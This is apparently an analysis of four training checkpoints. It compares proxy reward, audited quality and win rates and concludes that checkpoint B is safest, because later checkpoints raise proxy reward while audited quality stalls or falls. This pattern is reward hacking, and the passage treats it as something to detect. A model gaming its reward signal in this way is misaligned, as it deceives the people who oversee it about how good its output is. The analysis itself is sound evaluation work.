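The gap between proxy reward and audited quality is a useful warning but a poor stopping rule, because it grows from 0.08 at A to 0.26 at B even though B is clearly better. The changes in proxy reward and audited quality between checkpoints are more informative. From B to C, proxy reward rises by 0.40 while audited quality stays about the same. From C to D, proxy reward rises by another 0.40 and audited quality falls by 0.20.

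If individual gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two checkpoints has a margin of error of about 0.14. The audit can therefore distinguish B from D but not from C. The 3-point difference in win rate between B and C is also within sampling error on 500 prompts. B is the safer choice because it is closer to the reference model and so has had less opportunity to pick up faults that neither check covers.

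The judge and the gold model disagree about D, perhaps because the judge rewards polish or because the gold model undervalues a real improvement. People could find out which by comparing answers from B and D to the same prompts without knowing which checkpoint produced them, starting with the prompts on which the judge and the gold model disagree most.
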